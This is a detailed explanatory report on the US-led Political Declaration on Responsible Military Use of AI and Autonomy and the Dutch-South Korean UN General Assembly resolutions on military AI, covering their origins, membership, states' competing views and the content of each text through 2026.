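# The US-led Political Declaration on Military AI and the UN General Assembly resolutions on military AI

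## How the Declaration and the UN resolutions came about

Since 2023, governments have followed two diplomatic tracks to discuss how armed forces should use artificial intelligence (AI). The United States started one with the *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* (the Declaration), a two-page text of ten voluntary measures that states can publicly endorse. The Netherlands and South Korea started the other at the United Nations, where they have submitted a resolution on military AI to the General Assembly every year since 2024.

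The Declaration and the UN resolutions cover much more than weapons. Armed forces also use AI to sift intelligence, suggest targets, plan maintenance and screen staff for promotion. Lethal autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human action, have their own UN forum, a group of government experts that meets in Geneva and works by consensus. Palayer and Bruun (2025), in *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security*, report that after more than a decade of talks states still had no agreed definition of such weapons. The other military uses of AI reached the General Assembly only in 2024. Until then, states discussed them in smaller groups outside the UN, according to *Artificial intelligence in the military domain*, a page by the UN's disarmament office (UNODA). Sweijs and Romansky (2024), in *International Norms Development and AI in the Military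 Domain*, counted at least seven international initiatives on military AI by September 2024.

### Two kinds of non-binding text

A political declaration is a public statement of what the endorsing governments intend to do, and it is not legally binding. Steene and Jenks (2023), in *The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, write that the Declaration neither changes the existing legal obligations of endorsing states nor adds new ones. Steene, a Pentagon adviser on autonomous weapons, had worked on the Declaration, so this is probably close to the official reading. International humanitarian law, which governs conduct in armed conflict, applies to endorsing states as it did before.

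The UN's member states adopt General Assembly resolutions by vote or by consensus. On subjects like disarmament, the UN Charter lets the Assembly recommend but not legislate, so a resolution on military AI does not bind any state, including those that voted for it. A resolution can, however, assign work to the UN's own staff. In the UN General Assembly's *Artificial intelligence in the military domain and its implications* (2024), usually cited as resolution 79/239, member states requested a report from the Secretary-General and put the subject on the next year's agenda. The Declaration set up no secretariat or standing agenda, so its meetings depended on a government being willing to call them.

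Drafts on disarmament and security go first to the General Assembly's First Committee, where every UN member has a seat. Sponsors submit a draft, usually in October, and the committee votes on it a few weeks later. The committee then reports to the full Assembly, which takes the final vote, usually in December. The same states therefore vote twice on the same text, and accounts of resolution 79/239 often mix up the two votes. The First Committee approved it on 6 November 2024, and both sponsoring governments announced its "adoption" that week, but the full Assembly didn't adopt it until 24 December.

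Sweijs and Romansky explain why governments put effort into non-binding texts by drawing on a standard account in political science, in which a few governments first promote a norm and others follow once enough important states have accepted it. On this account, it matters how many states endorse a text and which ones do not. Sweijs and Romansky also note the method's weakness, which is that a state can sign for its reputation without changing its behavior.

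### The Declaration's launch, revision and membership

The US State Department unveiled the Declaration on 16 February 2023 in The Hague, at the first summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM). The Netherlands began the series of summits with South Korea as co-organiser. Companies, academics and campaign groups attend REAIM summits alongside governments.

That version had twelve practices instead of ten. DefenseScoop's *US trying to get other countries to agree to eschew AI* reported at the time that one provision was meant to keep AI out of the use of nuclear weapons. *The United States Unveils Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use* (2023), a note published for the American Society of International Law at the end of October, reported that no endorsing states had yet been announced. Palayer and Bruun write that some governments held back from endorsing the text because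 they thought the nuclear provision made nuclear weapons look legitimate.

The United States dropped the provision and, in November 2023, released the revised Declaration. This time support came quickly. Vice President Kamala Harris announced 32 endorsing states on 1 November, and the State Department listed 46, including the United States, on 13 November. The timing fits Palayer and Bruun's explanation, though months of diplomacy and a public appeal from Harris in London probably also helped.

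The number of endorsing states kept rising, but more slowly. Vergun (2023), in *U.S. endorses responsible AI measures for global militaries*, put it at 47 later in November. It was 51 in January 2024, when DefenseScoop's *US eyes first multinational meeting to implement new responsible AI declaration* (2024) covered plans for their first meeting, and 54 in late March. The latest official figure, which Palayer and Bruun take from the State Department, is 58 at the end of December 2024.

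The U.S. State Department's release of 13 November, *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* (2023), lists all 46 early members. Thirty-six are European, if Türkiye, Cyprus and the South Caucasus count as Europe. Four are African (Liberia, Libya, Malawi and Morocco), and the other six are the United States, Canada, Japan, South Korea, Singapore and Australia. No Latin American state is on the list. Later members broadened the group somewhat. Archived copies of the State Department's page show Ukraine, Panama, Ethiopia, Israel and New Zealand among the newer names, according to DefenseScoop's *Nearly 60 militaries now endorse U.S.-launched pledge on 'responsible AI'* (2024).

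China is not on the list of 46. It was still missing in March 2024, along with Russia, Iran, North Korea and India, according to Breaking Defense's *40-plus countries convening next week to thrash out 'responsible AI'* (2024). At least one online summary counts China as an endorsing state, an easy mistake to make because China did back two other texts on AI. It was one of 57 governments that agreed on a separate "call to action" on military AI at the Hague summit where the United States unveiled the Declaration. In November 2023, days before the State Department published its list, China also signed the Bletchley Declaration, a British-led text on AI safety in general.

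### The plenary of endorsing states

Endorsing states had promised to keep talking, and the United States wanted them to meet every year, with other members taking turns as host. The first plenary of endorsing states was on 19 and 20 March 2024 at the University of Maryland in College Park, outside Washington. The University of Maryland's *Global Leaders Convene at UMD to Advance Responsible AI* puts attendance at 161 representatives from 60 countries, some of them online. Of those countries, 46 had endorsed the Declaration and the other 14 came as observers, so the meeting was also a way to recruit more endorsing states.

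Much of the agenda came from the Pentagon, whose officials presented an online toolkit for checking AI projects against ethical principles. Other governments, including South Korea, Ukraine and the Netherlands, also explained their own policies. Bias in data was a recurring worry, because in a military system it might lead soldiers to mistake civilians for combatants.

The practical result was three working groups, which Breaking Defense's *US joins Austria, Bahrain, Canada, & Portugal to co-lead global push* (2024) described from interviews with US officials:

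- Assurance, under the United States and Bahrain, took the technical side: clearly defined uses, rigorous testing, and safeguards such as the ability to switch a system off.
- Accountability, under Canada and Portugal, dealt with people: training staff to know what a system can and cannot do, and giving them documentation that they can audit.
- Oversight, under Austria alone, covered legal reviews, supervision by senior officials and the reduction of unintended bias.

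The groups were to work for a year and report to the next full meeting, which participants expected in 2025 at a location not yet decided. All of these discussions were private and between governments. Mallory Stewart, the State Department official who opened the meeting, saw that as the main advantage because officials could talk frankly about the problems they were having.

On 29 October 2024, the endorsing states held a public side event at the UN called "Delivering Concrete Solutions". UN Web TV's announcement, *The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, presented the Declaration as a practical path for states, with exchanges between experts and help for less experienced countries. By then, the First Committee already had a different text on military AI before it.

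### The Dutch and South Korean resolution

Earlier in 2024, the General Assembly had addressed only civilian uses of AI. In March, the same week as the College Park meeting, it passed a US-led resolution on safe AI for sustainable development, and a Chinese-led one followed in July. The US had deliberately left out military uses. A senior official told reporters that the aim was a text everyone could accept, and that there were other places to discuss military AI, some within the UN.

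The Netherlands and South Korea set out to fill the gap. Both had endorsed the Declaration by November 2023, and both had hosted a REAIM summit. South Korea hosted the second, in Seoul in September 2024. According to the South Korean Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *ROK-led Resolution on Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain Adopted* (2024), the two countries had been working together on a UN text since early 2024. In roughly the same months, their officials were briefing the plenary of endorsing states.

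The UN General Assembly draft resolution *Artificial intelligence in the military domain and its implications*, dated 16 October 2024, lists 22 sponsors, including the United States. Sixteen of them appear on the State Department's November 2023 list of states endorsing the Declaration. The other six are Brazil, Chile, Kenya, Norway, the Philippines and Switzerland. The full Assembly adopted the October wording unchanged.

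The Government of the Netherlands mainly wanted the resolution to involve more countries in the discussion. Its *United Nations adopts Dutch AI resolution* gives the purpose as more frequent and more detailed discussion "with all the countries in the world", as a foundation for international norms. It lists the dangers that make this urgent: unclear responsibility when AI makes a mistake, machines making life-and-death decisions, and a new arms race. The South Korean ministry stressed the benefits of military AI as well as the risks, and the need to narrow the gap between rich and developing countries. It also drew attention to South Korea's standing, noting that this was only the third First Committee resolution the country had led since joining the UN in 1991.

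The Dutch and South Korean governments both traced the resolution to REAIM. The Dutch called it a result of the 2023 call to action, and the South Koreans said it built on their cooperation at the summits. Palayer and Bruun agree, and describe the resolution as carrying the spirit of the Seoul summit's outcome document into the UN. Neither government mentioned the Declaration in its announcement, although both belonged to it. The omission is weak evidence, since a press release about a UN vote has little reason to promote an American initiative, but it makes it hard to describe the resolution as an outgrowth of the Declaration. Both texts seem instead to have grown out of the 2023 Hague summit. There is also no sign that the United States saw a conflict between them in 2024, when it sponsored the resolution in the same weeks that it promoted the Declaration at the UN.

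### Timeline to autumn 2026

The Declaration process later went into suspension, so the entries after 2024 come from the UN and from REAIM.

- 16 February 2023: the United States unveils the Declaration at the first REAIM summit, in The Hague.
- 13 November 2023: the State Department names 46 endorsing states for the revised Declaration.
- 19–20 March 2024: the first plenary of endorsing states meets in College Park and forms three working groups.
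- September 2024: South Korea hosts the second REAIM summit, in Seoul.
- 29 October 2024: endorsing states hold their side event at the UN.
- 6 November 2024: the First Committee approves the Dutch and South Korean draft.
- 24 December 2024: the full Assembly adopts it as resolution 79/239.
- 5 June 2025: date of the report that the resolution had requested, the UN Secretary-General's *Artificial intelligence in the military domain and its implications* (2025).
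- Late 2025: the full Assembly adopts a second resolution, 80/58. Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security*, single out its main novelty, an agreement to hold informal exchanges on military AI in 2026.
- February 2026: Spain hosts the third REAIM summit in A Coruña, five months later than planned. The United States and China both stay out of its outcome text, according to Dawn's *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military*.
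- 15–17 June 2026: the informal exchanges take place in Geneva.
- Autumn 2026: the Netherlands and South Korea bring a third text to the General Assembly, this time with provision for a "structured dialogue", meaning further UN discussions on the responsible military use of AI.

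## Four views of how the two tracks relate

The Declaration and the UN resolutions initially shared many supporters, but governments now disagree about whether the two belong together. Many states explained their positions in submissions to the Secretary-General's report, *Artificial intelligence in the military domain and its implications for international peace* (United Nations, June 2025). Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin count replies from 31 UN member states, compared with 73 for a similar report on lethal autonomous weapons a year earlier. The United States is not among the 31, so the support for the Declaration in the 2025 report comes from other endorsing states. States continued the argument in the First Committee in November 2025 and at the informal exchanges in Geneva in June 2026.

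### Two tracks that complement each other

South Korea argued most directly for keeping both tracks. It wrote in its submission that UN discussions should work alongside REAIM, the Declaration and the expert group on lethal autonomous weapons, and called these efforts "mutually reinforcing and complementary". The reasoning is that a smaller group can work out good practice while the UN includes everyone else. Endorsing states have already agreed on a set of measures and can discuss them in private, but more than 130 UN members have never endorsed the Declaration. The United States, which co-sponsored the first UN resolution, seemed to share this view in 2024.

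The Dutch argument is mostly about pace. In UN Transcripts' *First Committee, 25th plenary meeting* (2025), an automatic transcript of the 6 November 2025 debate, the Dutch representative said that some states were ready to move quickly while others were still developing national approaches. The sponsors therefore proposed to go step by step, with no fixed endpoint. South Korea had argued in its submission that binding rules would be premature until states shared an understanding of what responsible military AI is. On this reasoning, a slow UN track is acceptable because states that want to move faster can do so elsewhere.

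Other endorsing states also saw no need to choose between the two tracks. New Zealand, which joined the Declaration in 2024, described it as part of building norms and said it also valued UN discussions. Singapore listed the Declaration among the texts it had endorsed and favoured a UN working group on military AI. The Netherlands said less about the Declaration, giving it one sentence in a passage otherwise about REAIM, and neither sponsor mentioned it when introducing the 2025 resolution. The sponsors seem to see REAIM as the main partner to the UN track and the Declaration as an extra.

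Some expert work supports the idea of a division of labour. In *The Nuts and Bolts of the Governance of Military Artificial Intelligence*, Afina and Persi Paoli (2025) found technical substance in the Declaration's measures on design, data, documentation and testing. In resolution 79/239 they pointed instead to features such as its invitation to scientists and industry to contribute views. In *Artificial intelligence in the military domain and its implications for international peace*, the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR) credits initiatives outside the UN with prompting the attention to military AI that the 2024 resolution built on.

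Mexico, which voted for the 2025 resolution, raised the most serious difficulty. Its representative told the First Committee that the sponsors had decided what "responsible" use means before UN members had a chance to agree on it. Mexico also objected that the text recognized talks among small groups of like-minded countries, and pointed to the gap between states that already use military AI and states that do not. If Mexico is right, the smaller group works out practice and also settles the vocabulary before other states join the discussion. The sponsors can answer that they consulted widely. The Dutch representative mentioned open consultations and a core group of supporters from several regions, and REAIM held regional meetings in Chile, Kenya, Singapore and Türkiye in 2024. But states can be consulted on a draft without having chosen its central concept.

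The two tracks can complement each other only while both are active, and the United States has suspended its work on the Declaration.

### Engagement outside the UN

The United States now holds that the UN is the wrong place for this discussion. After voting against the 2025 resolution, it said in its *Explanation of vote* that the Trump administration would reject any UN effort to "assert control over AI". It argued that the resolution risked being a first step towards a global regime with "centralized control" over a critical technology and over American forces, and that deciding the future of AI at the UN would violate national sovereignty and stifle innovation. The US representative nevertheless thanked the sponsors for their engagement and welcomed talks with other nations outside the UN.

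This argument is about where the resolutions are heading, and some evidence supports it. The 2024 resolution requested a report, the 2025 resolution set up three days of talks for the following year, and the sponsors' 2026 text provides for a structured dialogue. The Secretary-General has recommended steps towards a dedicated UN process to deal with military AI "comprehensively", and some states told him they wanted binding law. The Dutch promise not to presume an endpoint may reassure undecided states, but a government that opposes some of the possible endpoints still has good reason to object early.

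The United States also argued that it needed UN guidance less than other countries did. It called itself the "gold standard" for the use of AI and said its military was the first to issue a policy on autonomy in weapons and the first to adopt ethical principles for AI in military operations. This seems to imply that other countries can learn more from working with the United States than from negotiating a text at the UN.

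However, the non-binding resolution was far from centralized control. The UN secretariat estimated that the resolution's three-day meeting would cost about $77,600 extra, mostly for interpretation and documents. Several supporters of the resolution share the American concern about innovation. The Netherlands and South Korea both wrote in their submissions that governance should not hold it back. In the version of the US statement delivered aloud, the representative denied that human rights law was relevant to the subject. India also said that it did not accept human rights obligations in armed conflict, but it abstained on the two paragraphs concerned and voted for the resolution as a whole.

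The US position is also hard to read as a general rule about sovereignty, because in the same statement the United States joined the consensus on a UN cyber security resolution, which set up a permanent mechanism for talks on another technology with military uses. The United States may have accepted that mechanism because it works by consensus, which lets the United States block anything it dislikes. But the UN Disarmament Commission also works by consensus, and in 2026 the United States still opposed a discussion of emerging technologies there. The analysts Vestner and Cleobury write in Just Security's *AI in the Military Domain*, published after the Geneva exchanges, that this opposition left the commission able to meet only informally, to discuss its working methods.

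The US case against a UN role is weakest on the alternative. The US explanation of vote does not mention the Declaration, although the United States created it and it was the obvious example of engagement outside the UN. Pearson writes in *Military AI and the limits of multilateralism* that the Trump administration "torpedoed" the earlier US-led efforts, and notes that the United States also declined to sign the 2026 REAIM declaration. Vestner and Cleobury, more cautiously, say that Washington has become less supportive of REAIM but has not rejected it in the way it rejects a UN role.

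The United States has not cut off every part of the UN that works on military AI. ABC News' *New UN initiative will aim to tackle the military uses of AI* (2026) reports that UNIDIR's head, Robin Geiss, said in October 2026 that the institute's new centre on AI, peace and security had received funding from all five major nuclear powers, including the United States. The centre does research and convenes discussions but cannot adopt rules. The American objection therefore looks narrower than its language, and is probably more to UN decision-making on the subject than to UN work on it.

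### Russia's case against small groups

Russia also opposed the 2025 resolution, complaining that Western countries are using the UN to spread answers they worked out without everyone else. This is nearly the opposite of the United States' fear that the UN will take control.

In its 2025 submission, Russia called the REAIM summits "non-inclusive" and divisive, and said their outcome documents ignored the views of many states. It rejected the idea of "responsible" use as a Western concept with controversial criteria that international law does not recognise. It argued that discussing military AI in a narrow forum would be counterproductive, particularly if the forum left out major developers such as Russia. In the First Committee that November, Russia's representative said the resolution promoted an "exclusively Western approach" and gave too much weight to risks and human rights. Vestner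 and Cleobury report that at Geneva in 2026, Russia called the REAIM process "destructive".

Russia did not name the Declaration when making these criticisms. Neither its submission nor its First Committee speech on the resolution mentions it, and Vestner and Cleobury's account of the Geneva statement mentions only REAIM. Russia's objection to "alternative forums" that bypass the established ones, of which it gave REAIM as one example, would certainly cover the Declaration too. The criticism might even fit the Declaration better, because endorsing states hold their discussions in private and among themselves. But that is an inference from Russia's reasoning. Russia has actually criticised the summits, perhaps because the UN resolutions refer to them and because the organisers did not invite Russia after it invaded Ukraine.

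Many other states share Russia's complaint about ready-made answers. Mexico made a version of it while voting in favour. Iran told the First Committee that "responsible application" was ambiguous and tended to be restrictive, and that a few countries must not monopolise new technologies. The Secretary-General's report records that several states opposed the concept of norms for responsible use because it lacked consensus. But these critics want different things. Mexico wanted clear language on human control over AI, while Russia said that concepts like "meaningful human control" only politicise the discussion. A text that satisfied Mexico would probably have been harder for Russia to accept.

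Russia's preferred forum has changed. In April 2025 its first choice was the expert group on lethal autonomous weapons, which it considered broad enough to cover other military uses of AI. That choice fit poorly with its demand for inclusiveness, because only the 128 parties to the underlying weapons convention can vote there, although other states can attend. In Geneva it proposed the Disarmament Commission, where every UN member has a seat. Russia said it did not object to a multilateral dialogue on military AI, provided the dialogue was inclusive, worked by consensus and involved all the big powers.

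The commission is a reasonable candidate in principle, because it exists to discuss disarmament and make recommendations. India's representative, speaking about a different resolution, listed guidelines or recommendations that the commission had agreed on regional disarmament and conventional weapons in 1993, 1999 and 2017. Russia argued in 2025 that the commission could host an exchange of views at no extra cost. But Vestner and Cleobury call Russia's proposal mischievous, because Russia knew that the United States had just prevented the commission from meeting formally and would probably object again.

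A more basic objection is that consensus favours states that want no new rules. Russia has said that it sees no convincing grounds for new restrictions on AI-based weapons, and *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* (Klare, 2026) reports that its representative in Geneva adamantly opposed binding measures. Under consensus, Russia could block such measures on its own. Russia does not regard this as a defect, and in another statement on 6 November 2025 it said that the existing UN bodies were broadly the right ones and blamed the lack of progress on disarmament on Western states unwilling to negotiate as equals (UN Transcripts, *First Committee, 26th plenary meeting*, 2025).

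### One process under the UN

Many other governments want a new UN forum to take over most of the discussion. The usual proposal, which several states made in their submissions, is an open-ended working group. Any UN member can join such a group, which typically meets over several years to agree on a report. The Secretary-General called for a "dedicated and inclusive process" without specifying a format. Serbia wanted the UN to take the lead to prevent fragmentation, and at least one state replied that a new UN process would be inappropriate for now.

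Support for a new universal process had grown by the time of the Geneva exchanges. Vestner and Cleobury write that most states there wanted one, and that many saw a working group as the obvious choice. Some wanted it to focus on a few topics, such as confidence-building measures or the design of responsible systems. Klare reports only that states agreed further consultations would be useful, and that they had no consensus on what rules or pledges should result. The two accounts are compatible, since states can want a forum without agreeing on what it should produce.

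China is the most important supporter among the major military powers. It voted for the 2025 resolution, and in Geneva it backed a new UN process and accused the United States, which was absent, of weak oversight of its AI companies. But like the United States, it declined to sign the 2026 declaration from REAIM, a smaller forum. Vestner and Cleobury expect China to be careful about anything that would quickly limit its own armed forces, so its support for talks may not extend to rules.

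The idea also has support within the REAIM process. At the 2023 summit, the Netherlands launched an expert commission on military AI, which recommended a permanent and inclusive multilateral dialogue, according to the Hague Centre for Strategic Studies' *Responsible by Design*.

Vestner and Cleobury worry that overlapping talks in so many forums scatter effort and lose momentum, and that diplomats are already tired after UN working groups on cyber security, biological weapons and outer space. They accept that no single body will ever cover everything and propose a working group as a "center of gravity". American absence would weaken the group's claim to be universal, but they do not think states should wait. In their view, it matters more that every state can take part, and the United States could always join later.

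The sponsors can plausibly defend keeping more than one forum. Vestner and Cleobury expect them to argue that REAIM adds to a universal process by bringing in companies and other groups outside government. Kenya evidently sees value in REAIM, since it announced in Geneva that it would host a fourth summit in April 2027. The argument is weaker for the Declaration, whose meetings were between governments. The case for keeping the Declaration rests on the technical detail of its measures and the frankness of its private talks, which a large UN meeting cannot easily reproduce.

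The hardest practical question is how a working group would make decisions. If it could decide by majority, the United States and Russia would have little reason to take part. Vestner and Cleobury suggest that a consensus rule might make both more willing, because each could block an outcome it found unacceptable. But consensus could also lead to a weak outcome or none. The talks on lethal autonomous weapons, which work by consensus, ended in November 2026 with a watered-down agreement after opposition from the United States, Russia and others, according to CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). The agreement left open whether future measures would be binding.

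The cyber talks are a more encouraging precedent. In 2025 states, including the United States, adopted the cyber working group's final report by consensus and created a permanent successor. Iran's representative remarked that even in those talks, decades of discussion had not settled how international law applies. Consensus would probably be enough to bring Russia into a working group on military AI, but whether it would bring in the United States is less clear, given what happened in the Disarmament Commission.

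### The questions that divide the views

Much of this disagreement depends on two questions of fact. The first is whether the Declaration and the UN resolutions serve the same purpose. South Korea's position depends on their serving different purposes. If the texts mostly overlap, a single UN process could replace the Declaration with little loss. The second question is whether the UN track drew states and effort away from the Declaration. If it did, the two were rivals in practice, whatever their supporters intended. If the Declaration stalled because the US government lost interest, ending the UN track would not revive it.

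## What the Declaration and the resolutions ask of states

The Declaration and the UN resolutions share several principles but ask states for different things. States that endorse the Declaration promise to manage their own military AI in certain ways, while the resolutions mostly set up reports and meetings. So far, the texts support South Korea's view that the two tracks serve different purposes.

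### The Declaration's ten measures

The final text of the Declaration, which the U.S. State Department released in November 2023, has ten measures, lettered A to J. They apply to every military use of AI, from payroll to weapons. Steene and Jenks's commentary on each measure explains some of the wording.

- **A. Principles.** Armed forces should adopt the Declaration's principles and put them into practice. A foreign ministry's endorsement is not enough.
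- **B. Law.** States should take steps, such as legal reviews, to ensure that they use AI consistently with international law. They should also consider using AI to protect civilians better.
- **C. Senior oversight.** Senior officials should oversee the development and deployment of AI where the consequences are high. The Pentagon, for example, requires senior reviews of most autonomous weapons before formal development and again before fielding.
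- **D. Bias.** States should take active steps to minimise unintended bias. "Unintended" leaves room for deliberate preferences, such as a promotion tool that favours officers with language skills.
- **E. Care.** The people who develop, deploy and use a system should take appropriate care.
- **F. Auditing.** A state's own defence staff should be able to understand and audit a system's methods, data sources, design procedures and documentation.
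- **G. Training.** Anyone who uses a system, or approves its use, should know its limits well enough to judge its output in context. This is partly to reduce automation bias, which is people's tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without thinking.
- **H. Defined uses.** Each system should have explicit, well-defined uses, and engineers should design it for them.
- **I. Testing.** States should test systems rigorously within those uses and throughout their life cycles. If a system keeps learning after deployment, they should check that its critical safety features still work.
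- **J. Safeguards.** States should be able to detect unintended behaviour and respond to it, for example by switching the system off.

Some of these measures depend on others. Testers need a defined use (H) before they can tell whether a system is fit for it (I), and training (G) is much easier with good documentation (F).

Endorsing states also make six commitments. They will implement the measures, release "appropriate information" about how they do so, support other efforts towards responsible use, keep talking to each other, refine or add to the measures, and promote them to other countries. The text sets no deadlines or reporting format and assigns no one to check compliance.

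Six of the ten measures contain the word "appropriate" or "appropriately". Steene and Jenks defend this flexibility, arguing that testing and safeguards should be stricter where failure would do more harm. That is sensible in a text that covers both payroll and missiles. But the flexibility also makes it hard for outsiders to show that a state has fallen short, particularly because measure F, as Steene and Jenks read it, gives people outside the defence establishment no role in audits.

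### What the November 2023 revision changed

The first version of the Declaration had twelve practices, which the trade magazine *Inside Unmanned Systems* set out in "State Department Issues Declaration on Military Use of AI and Autonomy." The revision cut the list to ten by dropping the nuclear provision and moving the promise of further discussions into the commitments.

Under the nuclear provision, states would have kept humans in control of all actions critical to "informing and executing" decisions to use nuclear weapons. Because it included "informing", the provision would probably have covered some of the warning and intelligence systems that leaders rely on, as well as the launch itself. Only three of the 46 early endorsing states (the United States, the United Kingdom and France) acknowledge having nuclear weapons, so the provision would have had little practical effect on most of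 the others.

The ten remaining measures still apply to AI in nuclear forces. For instance, states should test these systems and have senior officials oversee them, but no measure now requires a human to control the decision to use nuclear weapons. UN members took up that idea in 2025 in resolution 80/23, which the United States opposed, according to the UN account of the session.

Several smaller changes made the Declaration looser:

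- The February text called for "appropriate levels of human judgment" as part of appropriate care. The November text keeps only the care, although measure G still refers to users' judgment.
- In February, states were to design systems so that operators could disengage or deactivate them. In November, deactivation became one example of a safeguard.
- The February text called on states to publish their principles for military AI. The revised measure drops the word "publish", and the commitments leave each state to decide what information is appropriate to release.
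- The February text said that future discussions should cover exports of military AI. The November text does not mention exports.

The United States may have cut the phrase about human judgment because it resembles the Pentagon's rule for autonomous weapons and is hard to apply to uses of AI like payroll. The November text also added references to automation bias and to using AI to protect civilians.

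### What the resolutions request

A General Assembly resolution has a preamble, which gives background and reasons, and numbered operative paragraphs, which contain what the Assembly decides, requests or encourages. Resolution 79/239 has nine operative paragraphs:

- Paragraph 1 affirms that international law applies to military AI at every stage of its life cycle.
- Paragraphs 2 and 3 encourage states to address the opportunities and challenges of military AI, nationally and with others, and to keep assessing what it means for peace and security.
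- Paragraph 4 encourages UN bodies to share knowledge about the subject, using voluntary contributions.
- Paragraph 5 encourages states to hold exchanges on responsible use, together with academics, companies and campaign groups.
- Paragraph 6 calls on states to help developing countries, on a voluntary basis, by sharing good practice and lessons learned.
- Paragraphs 7 and 8 request the Secretary-General's report and invite contributions to it from states, the Red Cross, scientists, industry and others.
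- Paragraph 9 puts the subject on the next year's agenda.

Only paragraphs 7 to 9 set definite tasks, mainly for the Secretary-General. None of the nine paragraphs sets out how an armed force should build, test or operate a system. The preamble comes closest, referring to the need for safeguards, including measures on "human judgment and control over the use of force". The United States co-sponsored the resolution containing that wording a year after removing "human judgment" from the Declaration's measure on care.

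Resolution 80/58, which the full Assembly adopted on 1 December 2025, followed the general encouragement to talk with an actual meeting. Its paragraph 9, as quoted by the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs, convened the informal exchanges for states to discuss the Secretary-General's report, proposals for norms, and next steps. The office had to support the meeting and, in autumn 2026, give the First Committee a written factual summary, which does not commit governments to anything.

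The agenda was similarly cautious. According to the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs' *Informal Exchanges on Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), the first session was meant to establish "a shared baseline" for the three days, starting with briefings on the resolution and the report. Non-governmental organisations also attended the gathering, which Klare calls the first of its kind under UN auspices.

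The 2026 text adds a provision for a "structured dialogue" on the responsible military use of AI. *UN to use Seoul-led resolution on AI in military for third year* (Nguyen, 2026), an article on the South Korean government's website, reports that the First Committee adopted the text on 30 October with 171 states in favour. The name "structured dialogue" suggests something more organised than the informal exchanges, though not necessarily a negotiation. Its importance will depend largely on whether participants have to agree on a report, as states in a UN working group usually try to do, or whether UN staff write another summary. The provision also keeps the word "responsible", which Russia, Iran and Mexico all criticised in 2025.

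### Where the texts overlap and differ

The table compares the Declaration with resolution 79/239.

| Subject | Declaration | Resolution 79/239 |
|---|---|---|
| International law | Legal reviews or similar steps, with emphasis on humanitarian law | Humanitarian and human rights law both apply |
| Life cycle | Measures apply at "relevant stages" | Names eleven stages, from pre-design to decommissioning |
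| Human responsibility | Responsible chain of command, senior oversight, trained users | Preamble refers to human judgment and control over force |
| Bias | Steps to minimise unintended bias | Preamble notes possible gender, racial, age and social effects |
| Sharing practice | Discussions among endorsing states | Exchanges among states and with outside experts |
| Testing and deactivation | Measures I and J | No equivalent measure |
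| Arms races, escalation, non-state actors | No reference | Preamble lists them as risks |
| Developing countries | No specific provision | Voluntary help and shared knowledge |

The first five rows show that the Declaration and the resolution agree on principles. But the Declaration includes measures on human responsibility and bias, while resolution 79/239 addresses both in its preamble, which doesn't call for action. A government could support the whole resolution without changing how it trains its officers or tests its software.

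The Declaration refers to "applicable international law" and singles out humanitarian law, but does not mention human rights law. Resolution 79/239 names human rights law in its preamble and paragraph 1. India, which rejects human rights obligations in armed conflict, abstained on similar wording in resolution 80/58. India also argued that human rights law is outside the First Committee's subject matter (Permanent Mission of India to the UN, *India's Explanations of Vote*, 2025).

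The International Court of Justice has taken a different view, holding that human rights protections do not simply cease in wartime. Resolution 79/239 leaves some room for disagreement by affirming that international law applies "to matters governed by it", without settling which matters those are. This evidently did not satisfy India when similar language came up a year later. The disagreement over human rights law probably matters most away from the battlefield. If an army collects data on its own citizens in peacetime to train a system, humanitarian law hardly covers this, while human rights law protects their privacy.

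**Definitions and scope.** The Declaration describes AI as the ability of machines to perform tasks that would otherwise require human intelligence. It treats autonomy as a spectrum involving systems that operate without further human intervention after activation. Resolution 79/239 does not define AI but explains "responsible" use, which for its purposes includes AI that is "human-centric, accountable, safe, secure and trustworthy" and that complies with international law. Mexico thought the sponsors had settled this kind of wording too early. The resolution also lists sale and procurement among the life-cycle stages, so its scope includes the arms trade, which the revised Declaration no longer mentions.

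The Declaration covers autonomous weapons along with all other military AI and has no separate rule for them. Resolution 79/239 largely leaves them to the expert group in Geneva, and the Secretary-General's report was to focus on other uses. According to SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, the expert group's task for 2024–26 was to work out elements of an instrument. States agreed in November 2026 to start drafting one over the next two years, according to The Brussels Times' *UN reaches agreement at conference on 'killer robots'* (2026). For now, a government developing an autonomous weapon would find more practical guidance in the Declaration than in the AI resolutions.

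**Risks between states.** The preamble of resolution 79/239 covers dangers that the Declaration does not mention, including arms races, miscalculation, a lower threshold for conflict, escalation and the spread of military AI to non-state groups. The Declaration is mainly about whether a system works lawfully and as its owner intends. A system could satisfy all of its ten measures and still frighten a neighbouring country into rushing out its own. The resolution has no specific measures against these dangers either, beyond encouraging states to study and discuss them.

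The Declaration and the resolutions do not rule each other out. Endorsing states commit to promoting the Declaration's measures in other forums, "without prejudice" to discussions already under way there. Resolutions 79/239 and 80/58 do not name the Declaration or REAIM, but the 2024 resolution, 79/239, acknowledges "national, regional, subregional and global efforts", which is broad enough to include both. It also asked the Secretary-General to catalogue existing proposals for norms, and resolution 80/58 put such proposals up for discussion in Geneva. The Declaration's measures could therefore enter a UN text if enough states wanted them there. The resolutions so far contain no measures as detailed as the Declaration's, so replacing it with the UN track today would lose most of the Declaration's practical content.

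### An example: a tool that recommends targets

Suppose an army wants software that searches drone video and intercepted signals for enemy artillery and ranks possible targets. An officer then decides which ones to attack. The Declaration and the AI resolutions both cover this kind of system. Diplomats would not usually consider it a lethal autonomous weapon, because a human selects the targets.

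If the state has endorsed the Declaration, its work starts before the software exists. The army should define the use narrowly (H), perhaps as finding artillery in open country. Finding individual fighters in a city would be a different use that needs its own tests. Since mistakes could kill civilians, senior officials should oversee the project (C), and lawyers should review it or the state should take some comparable step (B). Many states already have a treaty duty to review new weapons, but it is less clear that the duty covers software that only recommends targets, so the Declaration may add something here.

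During development, the army's own experts should be able to examine the training data and design records (F). If a private developer refuses to share them, the army will struggle to meet measure F, however well the software performs. The experts might find that nearly all the training images come from one region, and that elsewhere the software mistakes farm machinery for guns. The army should try to correct that bias (D) and test the software in the conditions where it expects to use it (I).

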